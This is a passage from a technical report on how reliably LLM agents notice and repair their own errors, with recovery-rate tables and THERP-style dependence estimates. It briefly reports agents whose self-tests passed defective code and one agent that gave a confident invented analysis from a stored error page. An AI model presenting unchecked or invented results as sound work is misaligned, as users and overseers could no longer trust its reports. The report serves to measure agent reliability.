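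The improvement was smaller than this figure suggests. On school mathematics, the model's blind spot fell from 97% to 35%, but it still missed 64% of the errors in its own turn. Part of the reduction came from the model correcting fewer of the user's errors, down from 65% to 56%. The training data may also matter, since Tsui used text written by reasoning models rather than the artificially inserted errors that failed in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*.

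Reinforcement learning can also train the skill, because it lets a model practise on its own mistakes. Kumar and colleagues used it in 2024 to train models to correct themselves, and Ma and colleagues used it in 2025 to teach both checking and correction. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* links both efforts to the idea behind Ranzato and colleagues' early work on exposure bias. *ReflectPO* (2026) extends this kind of training to agents by including examples of recovery in long tasks. In its preliminary experiment, before the training, Qwen3-8B recovered from only 18.74% of its erroneous steps in tool-using tasks, according to a judge model.

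### How agents' own checks perform in long runs

Asking a model to check its work at every step does not reliably help. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* tested this in the running-sum task by telling models to verify their previous total before each new addition, and to re-add all the earlier values if necessary. The Gemma3 models, which wrote out their reasoning, did better at first, but the checks filled their context windows sooner, and their accuracy then fell more sharply. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

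Agents working on more realistic tasks seldom catch their mistakes unaided. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* covers 2,518 runs by agents using models from the Claude, GPT-5, Gemini and other families. In 38.5% of the runs that contained a mistake, the agent never noticed the first one. When nothing was visibly broken, the agent caught that mistake on its own in only about one run in seven. Language models made these judgments from the agents' visible reasoning, so they may have missed silent corrections like those Chen and colleagues describe.

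Agents often noticed a mistake and still failed the task. Computer-use agents usually noticed their first mistake but solved only 19% of the tasks in which they had made one. Among the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues traced, the agent that had made the error, or the agent directing it, flagged a problem in 17. In another 14 runs, an agent only expressed uncertainty, for example by asking for verification, and no agent acted on it.

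*FeatureArc* (2026) comes closest to measuring a self-check in the form an analyst needs. In this benchmark, coding agents add features to a program in stages, and hidden tests show whether each stage works. The agents failed to notice the earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure. They noticed it in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those. They therefore noticed and repaired the error in only about 3.5% of the stages that followed a failure (own calculation), mainly because they rarely noticed it.

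The agents also ran their own tests, which passed at the end of 73.8% of stages. Only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages. Stages that passed the agents' tests but failed the hidden ones therefore made up 0.738 × 0.473 = 0.349 of the total. Since 0.496 of all stages failed the hidden tests, the agents' tests missed 0.349 / 0.496, or about 70%, of the defective stages. They also passed about 77% of the working stages, so defective code was almost as likely to pass as working code (own calculations).

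An agent that misunderstands a requirement may write code and tests that share the misunderstanding, which would produce this pattern. The hidden tests may also have covered behaviour that the agent had no reason to test. A passing self-test was even less informative when the stage followed a failed one, as only 24.5% of the stages that passed their self-tests in that situation also passed the hidden tests. The check may have been no worse in these stages, because code that already contains a defect is more likely to fail whatever the agent does.

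Error messages and results from tests that someone else wrote give the model outside information, so using them is different from intrinsic self-correction.

### Measuring the miss rate

A model's check of its own work should be judged by its miss rate, the chance that it misses an error the agent has made. Average accuracy can be misleading. If 1% of steps are wrong, a check that approves every step is 99% accurate but misses every error.

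The measurement also has to include the harm that a review does. Let e be the error rate before the review, m the miss rate and s the chance that the review spoils a correct result. The error rate afterwards is

em + (1 − e)s

If e is 0.01 and m is 0.1, as in the generator example, a review that never spoils a correct result lowers the error rate to 0.001. A review that spoils 1% of correct results raises the error rate to 0.0109, slightly worse than with no review (own calculations). The more reliable the agent is, the smaller the share of correct results its review can spoil before the error rate rises.

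The test should use errors that the same agent made on the same kind of task, with its earlier reasoning still in the context. In Tsui's results, models corrected most of the errors inserted into a user's message, but few of the errors they had made themselves and left uncorrected when those were placed there instead. An error should count as caught only when the agent has removed the wrong result and everything that depends on it. Measuring separately how often the agent notices, locates and fixes errors can show where a check fails, but the analyst needs to know how often the whole process succeeds.

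Until someone has made such a measurement, the cautious choice is to give the review no credit. A handful of successes is not enough to change that. If a check catches all of n errors, and the errors are independent of one another, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Chen and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 flagged every wrong claim in its own reasoning, but with only 10 to 13 trials in each condition, its true miss rate could still be above 20%. A model would have to catch 29 errors without a miss to bring the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate below 10% (own calculation).

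## Measuring recovery when tools and environments give feedback

An agent that reviews its own work sees only the context in which it made its mistakes, but a tool or a web page can add new information. An agent that is wrong about where a file is may plan around that belief for many steps, but a command to open the file will fail, and the error message will directly contradict the belief. A web page that stays the same after a click is weaker evidence of a mistake, because the page may just be slow. A failed test shows that a program is wrong, but often doesn't show where the error is.

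Some tools also stop an error from doing damage. The coding agent in *SWE-agent* (2024), which used GPT-4 Turbo, passed every edit to a linter, a program that finds errors such as a missing bracket. If the linter found a serious error, the edit did not take effect, and the agent could read the error message and try again on the unchanged file. The agent solved 18.0% of a set of software repair tasks with the linter and 15.0% without it. Six full runs with the linter scored between 17.3% and 18.7%, so random variation probably does not explain the difference.

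Other errors produce no warning. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) mentions an incident in which an agent system mistook a stored error page for the content it had requested and produced a confident but invented analysis. To measure how much a warning matters, Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, introduced one fault into each of many runs by six models. Some faults gave an explicit error, such as a timeout or a missing tool. In others, the tool returned a plausible but wrong value, such as a number off by 20% to 60%.

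Agents treated the tool's result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of trials with a wrong value. They also did so in 26.8% of trials in which the tool worked correctly. If agents that miss a fault still raise false alarms at this same rate, they detected about 88% of the explicit errors and 44% of the wrong values (own calculations).

### What to record for each error

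Noticing a problem, responding to it and solving it are separate events. In Kraishan's experiment, reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same families, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. The two groups recovered about equally often, so a recovery rate alone would not have shown either difference.

The most detailed records of agents' own errors come from Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*. For each error, they recorded three points in the run:

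- **Onset** is the step at which the error first occurs.
- **Recognition** is the first step at which the agent acknowledges the error or takes an action aimed at correcting it.
- **Repair** is the first step whose observed result shows that the error, or the obstacle it created, is gone.

They recorded separately whether the whole task succeeded. In one web task, an agent had to look up a flight. At step 3 it selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, and at step 4 it typed "SEA" there. It recognised the problem at step 5 and reopened the airline's site at step 8. The repair came five steps after the first error and three steps after the agent recognised the problem.

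Agents sometimes repair an error without showing that they recognised it. For example, an agent might keep switching between two product pages after learning that one product is over budget, then choose the other without ever describing the switching as a mistake. Of the 725 repaired errors that Duan and colleagues found, 172 were of this kind. Counting only the repairs in which the agent visibly recognised the error would lower the overall recovery rate from 51.7% to 39.4% (own calculations).

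### Recovery on desktop and web tasks

Duan and colleagues found 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs by desktop agents, which worked from screenshots in browsers and other applications, and a web agent, which worked only on websites. Agents repaired 54.8% of their errors on desktop tasks (659 of 1,202) and 32.8% on web tasks (66 of 201). Two language models generated the initial labels, and three researchers checked every one, though they could see the models' labels while checking.

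| Model and tasks | Runs | Errors | Errors repaired | Unrepaired errors per 100 runs (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, desktop | 304 | 588 | 45.6% | 105 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, desktop | 339 | 343 | 65.9% | 35 |
| Kimi K2.5, desktop | 343 | 271 | 60.9% | 31 |
| GPT-5, web | 273 | 201 | 32.8% | 49 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired a larger share of its errors than Kimi K2.5, but Kimi made fewer errors and so left fewer unrepaired. A recovery rate is therefore a measure of reliability only when reported with the error rate. Sonnet 4.5 also made about half as many errors per run as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and repaired a larger share of them. This conflicts with work on self-correction without feedback, which suggested that a better model's remaining errors are harder to fix.

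The gap between the two Claude models remains on tasks where all three desktop models made errors, so differences between tasks do not explain it. On these tasks, the recovery rates were 43.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 64.4% for Sonnet 4.5 and 52.7% for Kimi. The models also succeeded on different tasks. Of the shared tasks on which at least one model repaired all its errors, all three did so on only 7.8%.

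The gap between desktop and web tasks is harder to interpret. The web runs all came from one model in a different agent program, and their records had no screenshots or complete copies of the pages. Annotators needed evidence in the record to count an error as repaired, so they may have missed some repairs on the web. The comparison does not show that websites themselves make recovery harder.

The median repair took two steps after the error's onset on desktop tasks and three on web tasks. Agents typically recognised the error after about one step. When desktop agents visibly recognised an error and went on to repair it, they finished the repair within two more steps in 73.3% of cases. The slowest repairs took 78 steps on desktop tasks and 48 on web tasks.

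These medians cover only errors that agents eventually repaired, so they make recovery look faster than it is. On desktop tasks, agents had repaired half of all errors only after completing about 91% of their eventual repairs (own calculation). On web tasks, they never repaired half. The end of a run also limits recovery, because an agent cannot repair an error it makes at the last step. Kraishan limited each run to 15 tool calls, and 27% of runs reached that limit.

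An agent may also respond to an error without making progress. *Programming with Pixels* (2025) reports that computer-use agents tended to repeat a failed action instead of trying alternatives. In Kraishan's newer experiment, however, exact repetition was rare. Agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in 12.5% to 22.2% of trials, depending on the fault, but made three identical calls in fewer than 2%.

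Looping may be a better sign of a weak agent than poor recovery is. *LiveClawBench* (Long, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 recent models on personal-assistant tasks. Models' scores correlated at −0.58 with how much they looped and at +0.36 with how well they recovered from errors. With only 17 models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation with recovery runs from about −0.15 to 0.72 (own calculation), so recovery may be unrelated to score.

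### From repaired errors to completed tasks

Among the 727 runs in which Duan and colleagues found at least one error, agents completed 60.0% of the tasks when they repaired every error, 18.0% when they repaired some and 20.6% when they repaired none.

The groups of runs are not comparable, so the figures don't show that partial repair is useless or that repairing every error triples the chance of success. A run with partial repair must contain at least two errors, while a run with no repair may contain only one. A single unrepaired error can also be enough to fail a task. Easy tasks may make both full repair and completion more likely, which could help explain the high completion rate after full repair.

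Repairing errors and completing the task are different outcomes. Agents failed 40% of the tasks on which they had repaired every recorded error, perhaps because they ran out of steps or made errors that the annotators missed. They also completed about one task in five without repairing anything, so some errors were probably harmless.

To find out what a recovery action contributes, a researcher needs to know what would have happened without it. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, split runs of simulated household tasks into two copies at the same point. In one copy, the agent received a fresh observation of its surroundings, and in the other it carried on without one. They called it a rescue if only the copy with the fresh observation succeeded, and a harm if only the other copy did. The average effect is

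effect of recovery = rescue rate − harm rate

In their 300 test runs, Qwen3-14B completed 70.33% of the tasks without such help, even though three quarters (own calculation) of the runs contained an outdated or missing observation. A researcher who credited the recovery action with every success that followed it would mostly be counting runs that would have succeeded anyway.

Random variation between runs can instead make recovery look worse than it is. Kraishan counted an agent as recovered if it left the environment in the same final state as a run without a fault. By this measure, agents recovered from 60.4% of wrong values and 59.6% of timeouts. But two runs without any fault ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, so neither fault had a clear effect. Only a missing tool clearly lowered the rate, to 39.9%. The measure also does not cover what the agent tells the user, so an agent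 that reads a wrong price and reports it still counts as recovered if the final state matches.

### Whether one repair makes the next more likely

An agent that repairs an error has an example of a successful repair in its context, which might help it repair later errors in the run. Duan and colleagues looked for this effect by pairing each repaired error with every later error in the same run, which gave 613 pairs. Agents repaired the later error in 76.0% of pairs where both errors were of the same type, compared with 47.5% where the types differed.

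The researchers conclude that experience with one error helps agents recover from similar ones. But they included a pair of errors only if the agent had repaired the first, and this selection can produce the same pattern without any learning. A repaired error is probably of an easily repaired type, so a later error of the same type is probably easy to repair too.

A simple example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose there are ten equally common types of error. Agents repair five types 85% of the time and the other five 15%, and no repair influences another. After repairing one error, agents would repair 74.5% of later errors of the same type and 47.3% of those of a different type (own calculations). These rates are very close to the real ones, though the example does not prove that agents learn nothing.

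The evidence that later repairs are faster is also weak. When agents repaired both errors in a pair, the later repair took no more steps than the earlier one in 79.4% of same-type pairs and 52.5% of different-type pairs. These figures include ties, which are likely to be common when a typical repair takes two steps. If 40% of pairs tied and neither repair tended to be faster, the later repair would take no more steps in 70% of pairs (own calculation). Same-type pairs probably tie more often, since their errors tend to need the same correction.

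A better test would restart runs just before the later error, with the earlier error and its repair removed from half of the histories. If agents then repaired the later error less often in that half, the earlier repair must have helped. The existing pairs do show that the same type of error can return after a repair, because it did in 200 of them.

### Why published recovery rates differ

Published recovery rates differ by a factor of three or more, but they do not measure the same thing.

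| Source | Model | What counts as an error | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues, desktop | Three models | An incorrect state, with repeated failed attempts counted as one error | 54.8% |
| Duan and colleagues, web | GPT-5 | The same | 32.8% |
| *ReflectPO*, before training | Qwen3-8B | Every step that contains a clear error | 18.74% |
| Shahnovsky and Dror | GPT-4o-mini | Any departure from a human's sequence of actions | 31% and 36% |
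| *SWE-agent* | GPT-4 Turbo | An edit that the linter rejects | 57.2% |

Differences between models explain part of the variation. Qwen3-8B is much smaller than the models in Duan and colleagues' study, and even their three desktop models differed by 20 points. The unit of counting may matter as much. Suppose an agent makes ten errors, repairs five immediately, and repeats each of the other five over four steps without repairing it. It has repaired 50% of its errors but only 5 of its 25 erroneous steps, or 20% (own calculations). The difference between counting errors and counting steps could therefore produce most of the gap between the desktop rate and the one in *ReflectPO*.

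*ReflectPO* also used a strict standard. Its judge model did not count tool failures or reasonable but unsuccessful exploration as errors, and accepted a repair only if the record confirmed it. This excludes many events that produce an error message. The remaining errors can occur without one. In one of the paper's examples, a messaging task, an agent had to enter a 20,000-yuan budget in dollars, but it entered 20,000, and the tool accepted the number. The agent later noticed the mistake and entered 2,857.14.

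Similar step recovery rates can accompany very different recovery rates for whole runs. Qwen3-8B repaired 19.18% of its erroneous steps in a set of function-calling tasks and 17.48% in simulated customer-service conversations. It repaired every error in 17.95% of the function-calling runs that contained one, but in only 3.37% of the customer-service runs. The agent had more to repair in the conversations, where errors affected 28.74% of steps, compared with 16.27% in the function-calling tasks.

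Shahnovsky and Dror (2026), in *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents*, compared two web agents with recorded human solutions to the same tasks. They counted a deviation when an agent's action did not match the human's next one, and a recovery when the agent later matched one of the human's subsequent actions. The agent that chose one action at a time recovered from 36% of its deviations on average, and the agent that planned the whole task in advance recovered from 31%.

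A deviation is not necessarily an error. In the paper's example, scrolling down a page counts as a deviation, and an agent that takes a different but valid route may never return to the human's. Even on tasks it completed, the planning agent matched only 63% of the human steps. The rates therefore measure how often agents return to the human's route, which may be higher or lower than how often they repair real mistakes.

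In *SWE-agent*, the agent received explicit feedback because the linter reported every error it rejected. The paper states that any attempt at editing had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but this includes edits that worked the first time. After one failed edit, the chance fell to 57.2%. These rates imply that about 22% of first attempts failed and that 86% of the eventual successes needed no recovery (own calculations).

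The chance of a successful edit fell further with each additional failed edit. Failed edits in the context may have made the next edit worse, but difficult edits would also produce longer series of failures. A successful edit had no errors that the linter could find, but it could still have others. Among 248 unsolved tasks, a language model attributed 52.0% of the failures to solutions that were wrong or too narrow, which a linter cannot detect.

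### Which recovery rate an analyst may use

An analyst needs the probability that an agent will repair one of its own errors before the run ends, measured on similar tasks with a similar mix of visible and silent errors. For a desktop agent that uses Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best available figure is 65.9%. Its 95% interval is about 61% to 71% if the errors are independent (own calculation), and wider if errors in the same run tend to be repaired or left unrepaired together. The combined desktop rate of 54.8% is less suitable for any particular agent, because almost half of the errors it covers came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026, so an analyst studying a newer one should measure its rate directly.

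The recovery rate must also suit how the basic error probability was measured. If that probability comes from a count of separate errors, including those the agent later repaired, then a rate such as 65.9% is appropriate. If it comes from a count of erroneous steps, the recovery rate must count steps too. If it comes from finished work, it already reflects the agent's repairs, and no recovery rate should be applied. The 65.9% also includes errors that the agent noticed without any feedback, so an analyst who uses it would count self-checking twice by adjusting for it separately.

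Recovery rates measured on tasks with clear feedback do not apply to silent errors, which the coding agents in *FeatureArc* very rarely noticed and repaired. Agents may also fail to use evidence that does reach their context, as happened in the failed runs that Wang and colleagues traced.

Several of the published figures would overstate recovery:

- The 91.3% in Kraishan's experiment measures noticing, and the faults came from the tools, not from the agent's own mistakes.
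- The 76.0% for repeated types of error applies only after an agent has already repaired an error of the same type.
- In tasks that *SWE-agent* solved, 104 of 135 series of failed edits (77%) ended in a successful edit. Across all tasks, only 810 of 1,365 did (59%, own calculations), so a sample of successful runs gives too high a rate.
- The 90.5% for edits consists mostly of edits that never failed.

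The choice of recovery rate can matter more than any difference between models. Out of 100 errors on desktop tasks, a recovery rate of 54.8% leaves about 45 unrepaired. Using 90.5% instead would give fewer than 10, an underestimate by a factor of almost five (own calculations).

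## Estimating the degree of dependence and comparing it with a human operator's

An analyst who knows how often an agent fails and recovers still needs to know how much one failure raises the chance of the next. THERP expresses this as the degree of dependence, *a*, in the rule P(F2|F1) = *a* + (1 − *a*)*k*. Analysts normally choose *a* by judgement, but Yang and Park rearranged the rule so that anyone can calculate *a* from failure counts.

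### Calculating a from counts of failures

Subtracting k from both sides of the rule gives P(F2|F1) − k = a(1 − k), and therefore

a = (P(F2|F1) − k) / (1 − k)

The numerator is the rise in the failure rate after a first failure. The denominator is the largest rise possible, from k to certainty.

If the first action fails in w trials and the second also fails in m of them, P(F2|F1) is m/w, and

a = (m − wk) / (w(1 − k))

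Suppose an agent makes 100 errors, another error immediately follows 12 of them, and k is 0.03. Chance would account for 3 of the 12, so a is 9/97, or about 9%, with a 95% interval from about 4% to 17% (own calculations). The number of errors limits the precision, and an agent with a 3% error rate needs more than 3,000 steps to make 100 (own calculation). Even a long record of a reliable agent may therefore give only a rough estimate of dependence.

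Yang and Park set negative estimates to zero, which could hide cases in which an error message makes an agent more careful. Doing this before averaging also raises the average, so an analyst should average first.

### Values for student operators

Yang and Park applied the formula to students who raised the power of a simulated reactor from 2% to 50%. They chose students because professional operators rarely made errors on the simplified simulator. They reported eight pairs of actions, with 12 to 16 students for each pair, and found values of a from about 20% to 100%.

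Each value rests on only one or two students who failed both actions. One of the two values of 100% comes from a single student. The value of 20% comes from five students who failed the first action, one of whom also failed the second, so its 95% interval is 0.5% to 72%. Together, the eight pairs contain 10 double failures among roughly 23 first failures, or about 43%. The differences between pairs are no larger than chance would produce if they all shared that value (own calculations). The eight pairs therefore do not support Yang and Park's conclusion that a single level cannot describe the dependence between human actions, though that conclusion may be true.

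The values may also be too high. All eight pairs include at least one double failure. Yang and Park present these pairs as examples, so they may have left out pairs with no double failures, which would have given a value of zero.

Yang and Park also fitted an equation that predicts a from six features, such as whether both actions use the same part of the display. It gives 94% for two actions that match on every feature, and still 37% for two that differ on all of them (own calculation). A change of mental activity between the two actions, for example from diagnosing to acting, raised the predicted value by 28 points. Yang and Park suggest that actions that differ in this way may be successive phases of one job. An agent that plans and then acts on its plan has the same kind of connection between steps.

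The choice of k matters here too. Yang and Park used 0.001, a standard value for a simple action, because they assumed that earlier actions influenced every action in the experiment. But one action failed in a third of the trials. For the pair in which that action came second, a is 53% with a k of 0.001 and 30% with a k of one third (own calculation). The observed failure rate includes any effect of dependence, so the true k is probably below one third, but it could be far above 0.001.

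THERP's five dependence values had no documented empirical basis either, so there is no well-measured human figure to compare an agent's dependence with. The student data are consistent with high dependence, but also with much lower dependence.

### Values for language models

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) give the clearest counts for step-by-step work in *The Deterministic Horizon*. They tested twelve models on tasks that require exact tracking of a changing state, such as sorting a list by swapping neighbouring items. The models made an error in 3.1% of steps that followed a correct step and 8.9% of steps that followed an error. With the first rate as k, a is (0.089 − 0.031) / (1 − 0.031), or about 6%, which is close to THERP's low level of 5%. At THERP's high level, the rate after an error would have been 52% (own calculations).

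These must be mostly new errors. Correctly swapping two items in a wrong list leaves the list wrong, so comparing each list with the true one would have given an error rate near 100% after a first error.

The table adds the rates that Chakrabarti found for consecutive factual claims in long answers by Qwen3 models. "Mixed" answers contain both supported and unsupported claims. The last two columns are this report's own calculations, using different values of k.

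| Data | Error rate after a correct step | Error rate after an error | Relative risk | a, with k = rate after a correct step | a, with k = average error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, state tracking | 0.031 | 0.089 | 2.87 | 6% | 6% |
| Chakrabarti, mixed, 0.6B | 0.74 | 0.80 | 1.08 | 23% | 6% |
| Chakrabarti, mixed, 1.7B | 0.48 | 0.68 | 1.40 | 38% | 20% |
| Chakrabarti, mixed, 4B | 0.39 | 0.60 | 1.54 | 34% | 21% |
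| Chakrabarti, mixed, 8B | 0.29 | 0.50 | 1.71 | 30% | 21% |
| Chakrabarti, all, 0.6B | 0.74 | 0.95 | 1.28 | 81% | 21% |
| Chakrabarti, all, 1.7B | 0.44 | 0.84 | 1.93 | 71% | 40% |
| Chakrabarti, all, 4B | 0.33 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 63% | 42% |
| Chakrabarti, all, 8B | 0.23 | 0.65 | 2.85 | 55% | 42% |

The mixed answers exclude those that are wrong throughout, so they are the better guide to how one claim influences the next, although they do not remove differences in difficulty.

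### Why relative risk and a disagree

Relative risk, the error rate after an error divided by the error rate after a correct step, rises with model size in both of Chakrabarti's sets. But when *k* is the error rate after a correct step, *a* falls steadily with model size across all answers, and from 1.7 billion parameters upwards in mixed answers.

The two measures disagree because relative risk compares failure rates, whereas a compares success rates. The formula for a can also be written as

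a = 1 − (1 − P(F2|F1)) / (1 − k)

Dependence can be measured as the share of successes that disappears after an error. Across all answers, the smallest model's next claim was supported 26% of the time after a supported claim and 5% of the time after an unsupported one, a loss of 81% of its successes. The 8B model's success rate fell from 77% to 35%, a loss of 55%. The relative risk of failure ranks the two models in the opposite order. The smallest model already failed 74% of the time after a supported claim, so its relative risk could not exceed 1/0.74, or 1.35. The 8B model's failure rate started at 23% and almost tripled, to 65%.

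The exact relation is

relative risk = 1 + a(1 − k)/k

If a stays the same while k falls, relative risk rises without limit. This is why the state-tracking data can have the highest relative risk in the table and one of the lowest values of a. When errors are rare, an error can be three times as likely after a previous error even if dependence is low.

The difference becomes serious when an analyst applies a result to a more reliable agent. If the new agent has a k of 0.01, applying a = 30% from the 8B model's mixed answers predicts an error rate of 31% after an error, while applying the relative risk of 1.71 from the same answers predicts 1.7%. No experiment has shown that either measure stays constant as k changes. At the 3.1% rate in the state-tracking data, the same two assumptions predict 32% and 5.3%, and the observed 8.9% is much closer to the second figure (own calculations). This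 is weak evidence because the tasks and models differ, but it is a reason not to apply a value of a from error-prone claims to reliable tool calls.

### Choosing k

The error rate after a correct step is only a proxy for k, because a correct step may also influence the next one. Tetter, Gunter and Presley (2021) define dependency to include the effect of an earlier success as well as an earlier failure. Swain and Guttmann likewise give separate equations for the step after a success. Boring (2015), in *A dynamic approach to modeling dependence between Human Failure Events*, notes that analysts rarely use the part of the model that covers successes.

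If the same a applies in both directions, a success reduces the chance that the next step fails from k to (1 − a)k. The rate after a correct step is then lower than k, and using it as k makes a too large. Subtracting the two conditional rates gives

P(F2|F1) − P(F2|S1) = [a + (1 − a)k] − (1 − a)k = a

where S1 is success on the first step. Under this assumption, a is simply the difference between the two error rates. Using the average error rate as k gives the same answer when all steps have the same average. For the 8B model's mixed answers, the two conditional rates imply an average of 0.29 / (1 − 0.21), or 0.367. With that as k, a drops from 30% to 21% (own calculations).

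The choice of k can reverse the trend in a as models grow. Across all answers, a falls from 81% to 55% with model size if k is the error rate after a correct step, but rises from 21% to 42% if k is the average error rate. So neither Chakrabarti's relative risks nor these values of a can show whether larger models' errors are more dependent. When errors are rare, the choice makes little difference, and in the state-tracking data a is 6% either way.

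The average rate is a poor choice when two actions have very different error rates. *Human Failure Event Dependence* (Herberger and Boring, 2016) gives an example in which one event has a probability of 0.7 and the next 0.04. The second event can occur in at most 0.04/0.7, or 5.7%, of the cases in which the first occurs, because its total probability would otherwise exceed 0.04. Yet THERP's equation for low dependence gives 8.8% if k is 0.04 (own calculation). The contradiction arises because 0.04 is the overall rate, which already includes the effect of the first event. The same problem could arise when an agent finds a file with a difficult search and then opens it with a simple command.

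Even when the previous step is correct, an older error may still be in the context. If that older error does harm, the error rate after a correct step is too high to serve as k, and the estimate of a comes out too low. Guo and colleagues fitted an error model to GPT-4o's results in which the baseline error rate is 2%. If k is set to that rate, their data give an a of 7% instead of 6% (own calculation), although they caution that they did not directly measure error rates after fully correct histories.

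None of these choices removes the effect of difficulty. Suppose that in a state-tracking test, a tenth of the runs have an error rate of 16% per step, the rest have a rate of 2%, and no error influences another. The error rate will then be 3.2% after a correct step and 8.6% after an error, almost exactly what Guo and colleagues found. Their fitted error rate also rises by 0.1 percentage points with each step, but over 60 steps that rise alone would produce rates of only about 5.1% after a correct step and 5.7% after an error (own calculations). Differences between runs are therefore the more serious alternative explanation, and the 6% could include little or no influence of one error on the next.

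The best way to estimate k is to give the model the same step with and without an earlier error. Cheng and colleagues made such a comparison by giving models a mathematics problem with and without a wrong solution before it. Since a is the share of successes lost, the models' accuracies imply values of about 2% for Gemini 3 Pro, 3% for GPT-5, 31% for Qwen3-32B and 65% for GPT-OSS-20B (own calculations). The wrong solution was to the same problem, so these values may overstate the effect of an error on a new step. Still, a can differ greatly between reasoning models and can be small in strong ones.

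### What the rules for human operators would predict

Without counts, analysts choose a level of dependence based on features of the situation. In SPAR-H, a simplified method for nuclear plants that uses THERP's five levels, they consider whether the two actions share a crew and a location, how close in time the actions are, and whether there are additional cues. *Dependencies in HRA* (He, Andersson and colleagues, 2016) compared the factors in six guidelines and methods, and all six included the crew and the timing.

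An agent's steps all come from one model in quick succession, so applying these rules literally would give high or complete dependence (50% or 100%). Both values are far above the 6% from state tracking.

Applying the rules literally can overestimate dependence in people too. He and colleagues describe a simulator study in which some crews failed to start emergency cooling before the steam generators ran dry, but all of those crews then started it in time to prevent core damage. Most analysts who had used a THERP-based model to predict the second action gave it a higher chance of failure than the results supported. By then the crews had more time, fewer competing tasks, and new signs that their water-level instruments were unreliable. The study recommended paying more attention to how the situation and the information change, and less to fixed features such as having the same crew.

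Whaley and Kelly (2012), in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, explain why those features can mislead. The same crew and a short interval make a wrong understanding of the situation more likely to persist, but they do not create dependence themselves. In their example, operators at a shut-down reactor fail to recognise that it is losing cooling water, perhaps because they do not believe the instruments showing the water level falling. Later the pumps begin to malfunction and alarms sound. Whaley and Kelly judge the same crew's next action to be independent of the first failure because the alarms would force the operators to reconsider.

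New information breaks dependence only if operators change their understanding rather than explain the information away. This condition is important for agents because they receive a new observation after almost every tool call. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues traced, agents rarely acted on contrary evidence. An analyst should therefore lower the estimated degree of dependence after a new observation only if there is evidence that this kind of observation leads the agent to drop its false belief.

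The size of an action also affects how much dependence to assume. THERP's dependence levels were meant for small subtasks such as pressing buttons and turning switches. Whaley and Kelly describe dependence as the rule among such subtasks and the exception between whole groups of tasks. Boring suggests that dependence between subtasks might even end at the boundary between groups. A single tool call is closer to a subtask, while finding a fault and then documenting it are closer to two groups. An analyst could reasonably use a higher value of *a* within each part of an agent's job than between parts, provided that the later part does not use a wrong result from the earlier one.

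### How an agent differs from one operator

A person's mistaken idea can fade. Whaley and Kelly cite research that working memory holds about four items and depends on rehearsal and cues, so an interruption, a shift change or even a restroom break can make an operator look at a problem afresh. An agent, however, reads a verbatim transcript in which an hour-old error is as legible as a new one, and a pause has no effect unless the context changes. A long context can make a model overlook old errors, but it can also make the model overlook their corrections.

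Slips also have a lasting effect because they stay in the transcript. Whaley and Kelly argue that a slip by an operator who understands the situation does not make the next error more likely. The agent in the running-sum example made a slip when it wrote 76 instead of 67. At the next turn, however, 76 was the only current total in its context, so the slip had become a false belief. A person might remember having meant to write 67, but the agent can recover the right total only by recalculating it or finding it elsewhere.

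An agent is in one respect easier to make independent than a human operator. Whoever runs the agent can erase an error from its context and restart from the text before it, while nobody can remove a belief from a person's memory so exactly. Erasing the text does not repair damaged files or change the model's weights (its learned parameters). A new copy with an empty context may repeat an error caused by a gap in the model's knowledge, so a second copy is more like the same person on another day than like a different person.

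An agent also has no fatigue or stress, which are important sources of shared failure for human operators. In Boring's approach to simulating dependence, all of it comes from shared conditions such as stress, which build up gradually and linger after the event that caused them. The closest equivalent for an agent is a long context, which can lower accuracy at every later step even if it contains no errors. An analyst who has already raised k to allow for this should not raise a for the same reason. Whaley and Kelly warn against the same double counting when stress or time pressure has already raised an operator's error probability.

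One common rule for judging whether people's failures are independent fails badly for agents. He et al. propose treating two failures as independent if a successful action separates them, since the success may show that the operators' mindset has changed. In the running-sum example, the agent adds 18 correctly at turn 4 but adds it to a wrong total, so the error carries forward. The rule makes sense for an agent only if the successful step would have exposed or replaced the wrong result.

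### Separate answers for carried errors, fresh errors and self-checks

An agent resembles a single operator with highly dependent actions for some kinds of failure but not for others. A single value of a for all steps would cover both links where failure is almost certain and links where an error has little effect.

**Carried errors.** A step depends completely, or almost completely, on an earlier error when it needs the wrong result and nothing in the context corrects it. In the ledger experiment, the model kept counting from the altered number in all 20 runs, which puts the 95% lower limit on the chance of carrying the error at 86% (own calculation). But regular reminders of the true count soon corrected the error. A step that does not use the wrong result cannot inherit the error. The value of *a* therefore applies to a particular link between steps, and an analyst needs to know which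 later steps use which earlier results.

For **fresh errors**, the measured dependence is mostly low to moderate, and the rules for human operators overestimate it. It is about 6% in state tracking and 21% to 30% in the 8B model's mixed answers, but differences in difficulty could explain much of either result. The invented example given earlier for the mixed answers would give 29% (own calculation), even though no claim in it influenced another. Controlled experiments show that errors can cause new ones, but the effect was small in the strongest models that Cheng and colleagues tested, and the Qwen3 models stopped self-conditioning on the running sum when thinking was on. For a strong reasoning model untested on the task in question, 5% is a plausible starting value, and 30% is a more cautious one. Neither value allows for a context that already contains dozens of errors, because an estimate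 from neighbouring pairs measures only the effect of the last step.

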